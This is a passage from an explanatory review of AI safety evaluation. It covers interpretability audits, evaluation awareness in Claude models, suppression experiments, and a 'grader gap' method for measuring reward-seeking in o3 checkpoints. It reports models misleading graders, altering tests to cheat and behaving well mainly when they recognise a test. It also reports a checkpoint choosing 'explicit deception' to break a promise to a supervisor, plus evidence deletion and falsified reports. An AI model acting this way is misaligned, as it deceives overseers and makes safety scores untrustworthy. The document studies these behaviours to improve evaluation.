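The experiment shows that an auditing tool can look more than twice as good simply because of how researchers prepared the test. The figures of 41.1% and 16.3% are not estimates for current systems, because these models had only about a billion parameters and a taste for Italian food is very different from a secret goal. Both Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

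Another response is to measure realism directly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several criteria for a realistic planted behaviour and finds that they correlate with how easily auditors can detect it. It also warns that Goodhart's law may apply, since researchers could optimise a model for the criteria without making it more realistic.

Planted goals can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Developers may train a model not to confess, as Marks and colleagues did. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly on a behaviour may not need to reason about it in writing, which leaves less evidence in the transcripts. So the bias probably depends on the detection method. Audits with planted goals are likely to overstate how well tools that read activations would find accidental goals, and may understate how well people would find them by reading transcripts.

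A failed audit is therefore more informative about some tools than others. If a tool that reads activations can't find a goal that leaves unusually clear traces, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one. Finding the clear goal is much weaker evidence that the tool would find subtler ones.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search models' answers to real users for anything unexpected and then find the cause by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 answers, for instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks random numbers. After the agent renamed the program's variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it in only 1 of 30.

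The researchers turned these experiments into questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and predicted whether an edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models it judged. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

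Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of evidence the tools provide. A planted goal often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as the topic of reward models during a conversation about omelettes. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. NLA descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

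The test covers only behaviour that people can explain by changing the prompt, so they don't need interpretability to explain it. A tool might still be useful where no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model internally represents its situation as a likely test when its output doesn't mention this. But nobody can check the tool's answer in those cases, so its failure in cases that people can check is a reason for caution. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which developed NLAs, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

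Interpretability has also helped to explain some faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Anthropic to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which only the questions had been translated into English. In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool.

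In both cases, people or automated tests noticed the behaviour before anyone examined the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the causes that NLAs had suggested in these and two other published cases. This makes NLAs look less necessary, although whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, and a list of plausible guesses doesn't show which one is right.

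The closest case to an internal discovery involved Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. NLA descriptions indicated that the model added the line to mislead a grader, though it never wrote down that motive. But the macro was visible in the program, so a grader that searched for macros would have caught the violation.

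There appears to be no published case in which interpretability revealed an unplanted fault in a released model before behavioural metrics did. The amount of computation required may be part of the reason. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone therefore has to choose where to look, usually because the model has already behaved strangely. Probes and sparse autoencoders need so much less computation that a developer might be able to run them continuously, but they can only detect concepts they have learned.

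## Safety tests that the model recognises as tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it will deceive people, help criminals or take harmful actions on its own initiative. The metric is how often it misbehaves in these tests, and the goal is good behaviour in real use. Scores have generally improved, but models have become more likely to recognise that a scenario is a test. Some Volkswagen diesels kept their emissions low only when their software detected a test. A language model's good behaviour might also depend on recognising a test, even if nobody intended it to.

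*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Reward-seeking* is behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Either can make a good safety score misleading.

### Why a good score is ambiguous

Suppose one model is honest because it shares its developer's aims, and another because it expects the grader to reward honesty. As long as the grader does reward honesty, both models behave alike and get the same score, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward, so training creates no pressure to change its motive. The two models would behave differently if nobody was checking, or if they knew of a fault in the grader.

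A score can also mislead when a model simply behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose that it never misbehaves in those tests. Then

rate of misbehaviour in tests = (1 − r) × u

where r is the share of tests it recognises and u is its rate of misbehaviour the rest of the time. If an older model recognises 10% of tests and u is 10%, it misbehaves in 9% of tests. If a newer model has the same u but recognises 60% of tests, it misbehaves in only 4%. The score has improved by more than half, although the two models would behave equally badly in real use.

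An evaluator who discards every test in which the model mentions its suspicion will still underestimate the rate of misbehaviour if the model recognises some tests without saying so. If the newer model mentions its suspicion in only half of the tests it recognises, 70 of every 100 tests remain, with four cases of misbehaviour among them. The corrected rate is 5.7%, still well below the true 10%.

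### Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicions

Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an automated auditor that acted out variations on about 400 scenarios, while another Claude model scored the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, the previous best. In a separate set of scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail, sabotage or fraud, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 attempts.

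Sonnet 4.5 also often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. In one conversation, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then abruptly switching to the opposite one. The model objected that people don't change their minds this way and added, "I think you're testing me". Remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts.

Two outside organisations found the same tendency in an early version of the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the model made unprompted remarks about being in a test in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while other models did up to 12% of the time.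 But in at least some tests, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the lack of deception.

The UK institute also asked models directly whether a scenario was a test or real use, and Sonnet 4.5 was no better at telling the two apart than earlier models. It seems only to have become more inclined to consider that a scenario might be a test.

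The tests that Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised probably don't explain the improvement on their own. By the formula above, recognising 13% of tests would lower the rate of misbehaviour by only 13%, and halving the rate would require recognising half of them. However, its remarks about being tested were concentrated in the least plausible scenarios, which may also have provoked the most misbehaviour in earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised many tests without saying so.

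Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more realistic by having another model reject those with obvious clues that they were tests. This reduced measured evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The increase is small, but the filter removed only some of the awareness.

### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model's activations with those of a version from early in the final stages of training. On several tests for misalignment, features for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among those that had grown most. On one test, the researchers measured only the activations produced by the scenario itself, so the growth there could not simply reflect remarks the model had already written.

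To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it. They used ten autoencoder features and four directions that they calculated from pairs of sentences. For example, one sentence described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. The calculation was

direction = (activation after the first sentence) − (activation after the second)

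new activation = activation − s × direction

where s is the strength of the change. Subtracting the direction pushes the model towards representing its situation as real.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Highest rate after suppression | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations written by an AI model (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of a competitor's research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
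| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features on the first test. Remarks about testing fell less, and the model took no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the same size would cause misbehaviour. The control is less convincing for the directions made from sentence pairs, because they may not have had the same strength as the random features.

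On the first test, suppression restored up to about four-fifths of Sonnet 4's misbehaviour, but on research sabotage it restored only about a tenth, assuming the highest rate was 4%. The first test closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognise that particular type of scenario.

The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results, most of which were between zero and 5%. If all 14 directions had a true rate of 3%, and their results varied independently, at least one would reach 6% by chance about two times in three. But suppression may leave some of the recognition in place, so even the highest result could be too low.

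One example suggests that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. In the scenario, the model had improperly shared its company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted the files.

But suppression can have side effects. In that example, the model didn't reason about the deletion, which was unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may simply have impaired its reasoning. The researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression by trial and error and excluded garbled responses, but a coherent response can still be less thoughtful than normal. A direction might also combine the recognition of a test with the model's ethical concerns, so removing one would weaken the other. Anthropic considers this less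 likely because neither the sentence pairs nor the features' labels referred to good or bad behaviour.

The researchers also looked for the effect without interfering with the model. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which responses would be misaligned. This supports a link between recognising a test without mentioning it and behaving well, though the features explained little of the variation.

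Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model usually became too willing to follow harmful instructions, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation is less alarming than deception, but the test would still overstate how safely the model behaves when nothing reminds it of those principles.

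### Evaluation awareness in newer models

In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its old blackmail and fraud scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, Haiku often mentioned that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to show how it would act in a real situation.

With newer models, good scores and signs of awareness continued to appear together. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin". Anthropic also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models to date, because a more capable model can do more harm in the rare cases when it misbehaves. The model mentioned tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, although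 hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how they were worded. By then, Anthropic was also measuring unspoken awareness and repeating the suppression experiments.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures; for example, it was much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. The card also describes "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how graders would judge its work, with only modest effects on behaviour.

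Some of this reasoning was unstated. A monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. A model can represent its grader and still do what its developer wants, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues of their research, stresses that this finding concerns awareness and does not directly measure reward-seeking.

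The 5% depends on the monitor's errors, and it is not a rate of misbehaviour either. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in twenty ordinary episodes, the whole 5% could be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 10%.

Other measurements of Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested were somewhat inconsistent. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the UK institute found the model could distinguish real usage data from synthetic versions of the same tasks 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. If half of the data were real, guessing would give 50%. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, but that results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

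Three more releases followed that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models were about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and showed significant awareness of tests and grading, which they did not always put into words. Fable 5's internal representation of the grader also seemed to affect its behaviour during training. Højmark and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures but mentioned tests significantly more often, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties.

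Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It did so because it had become less certain after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Believing that a situation is a test can make a model behave better, but it can also make a harmful action seem harmless to the model.

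### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested shows what it might do if it thought the situation was real, but not whether it would side with its grader against its users or developer. OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a way to measure the latter and published it in July 2026.

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models can treat such a statement as a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between the grader's preference and the users' was a test, so it wrote its code the way the users wanted. It may have done so because it cared about the users, or because it thought siding with them would earn a better grade.

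Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through training:

1. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. The other party is the users, OpenAI's leaders or, as a control, European Union law.
2. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
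3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

One choice of style was between list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, and ordinary loops. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (share when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

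Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is +30 percentage points, so the model leans towards the grader. An equally strong lean towards users would give −30. If merely mentioning comprehensions in the documents made both copies use them more, both rates might rise to 80%, but the gap would be zero.

The two parties' wishes must conflict because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leaders endorsed the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader could assume that users shared the grader's preference, and follow it to help them.

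A gap in percentage points can look small when both rates are near 0% or 100%, so the researchers also compare log-odds, which are log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate of p. In the example above, the log-odds for 70% and 40% differ by 1.25. Rates of 99% and 95% are only four points apart, but their log-odds differ by 1.65.

### How the gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

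The average gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks, including the more realistic programming exercises.

A preference for one style of code is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then complete a programming task that required it.

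| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance alone can't explain either gap. Someone who tested only the late copy that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, but couldn't have told from that score how much its honesty depended on the grader.

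In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled both preferences and chose to follow the grader's, describing its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs. The gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

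Before the extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that expected a reward for finishing. The documents about finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, while those about honesty changed it a lot. This is consistent with the model having already learned during training to expect rewards for finished tasks.

### Checks on models with known preferences

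To check the method on models with known preferences, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, the method identified the correct party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, but they had no independent way to tell a poorly trained model from a mistaken measurement.

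A fairer experiment used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in that training. The grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three opposing parties, was as follows.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
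| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to satisfy graders more generally. Redwood's staff had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned this tendency more strongly than Kimi K2.5. But the two models' gaps are not directly comparable, because the documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leaders, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

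The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points without any deliberate training to cheat, so a single sizeable gap doesn't show that something has gone wrong. A rise from a baseline, such as an earlier checkpoint, is more informative.

### Other explanations for the gap

Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the honesty results don't show how the released model behaved. They also come from a single training run of an old model. Safety training might have reduced the gap, or it might mainly have taught the model that graders reward honesty, in which case it would do better on honesty tests without becoming honest for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a serious danger, but their experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

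The documents may also change more than the intended belief. Articles about graders could be more convincing than articles about EU law, or bring in other associations. The researchers matched the amount of text and the general tone for each party, but they didn't broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training. In the honesty test, both early copies broke the promise much less often than the original checkpoint, so the documents had some effect beyond the belief about the grader. Taking the difference between two copies removes only effects that are equal in both.

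Every checkpoint received the same documents, so faults in them can't by themselves explain why the gap grew during training. But later checkpoints might have learned or remembered the documents better. The steadier results for pairs without the grader don't rule this out, because a model that was indifferent between users and OpenAI's leaders would have no gap however well it remembered their preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

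A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one, because on an unfamiliar model it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had little effect. The researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method gave reliable results, and in complicated tasks models sometimes failed to use what they had learned. Future models might also realise that someone had implanted the belief.

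### How much of the improvement is real

There is good evidence that some of the improvement is real. The finished Sonnet 4.5 did not behave worse than Sonnet 4 in any of the suppression experiments. An earlier version sometimes did, so later training seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also did better in situations that could easily occur in real use and gave it no way to know it was being tested, so it couldn't have been adapting its behaviour to the test.

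Before the release, Anthropic's employees used Sonnet 4.5 for programming, and a monitor that checked about 10% of its actions found no increase in concerning behaviour. This is also reassuring evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was no worse than earlier models, but it is weaker evidence that the model was twice as good. If an older model did something concerning in two of every 10,000 actions and a newer model in one of every 10,000, even a monitor that made no mistakes would have to check about 235,000 actions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

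The opposing case rests partly on what the tests can't detect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that most of the evaluators are Claude models, which may share assumptions. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic partly addressed the last problem by repeating its audit with OpenAI and Google models among the auditors and judges. Sonnet 4.5 still ranked safest, though only slightly ahead of GPT-5, and Anthropic had not put these scenarios through the realism filter.

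Sonnet 4.5's improvement was probably real but smaller than the scores suggest. This conclusion is less certain for newer models, which appear to be better at distinguishing tests from real use and may more often recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's finding that this awareness has modest effects on behaviour depends largely on suppression experiments, which can remove only the representations that researchers have found.

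Running more of the same tests would not resolve the question, because recognition would affect them too. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring the grader gap throughout training, so that developers can see whether it is growing before they have to rely on a safety score. Evaluators can also build tests from real usage and check whether the model can tell the two apart. Opus 4.8 was wrong 21% of the time when it had to choose between them. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and the closer a model gets to that rate, the less its good score can depend on recognising the test.
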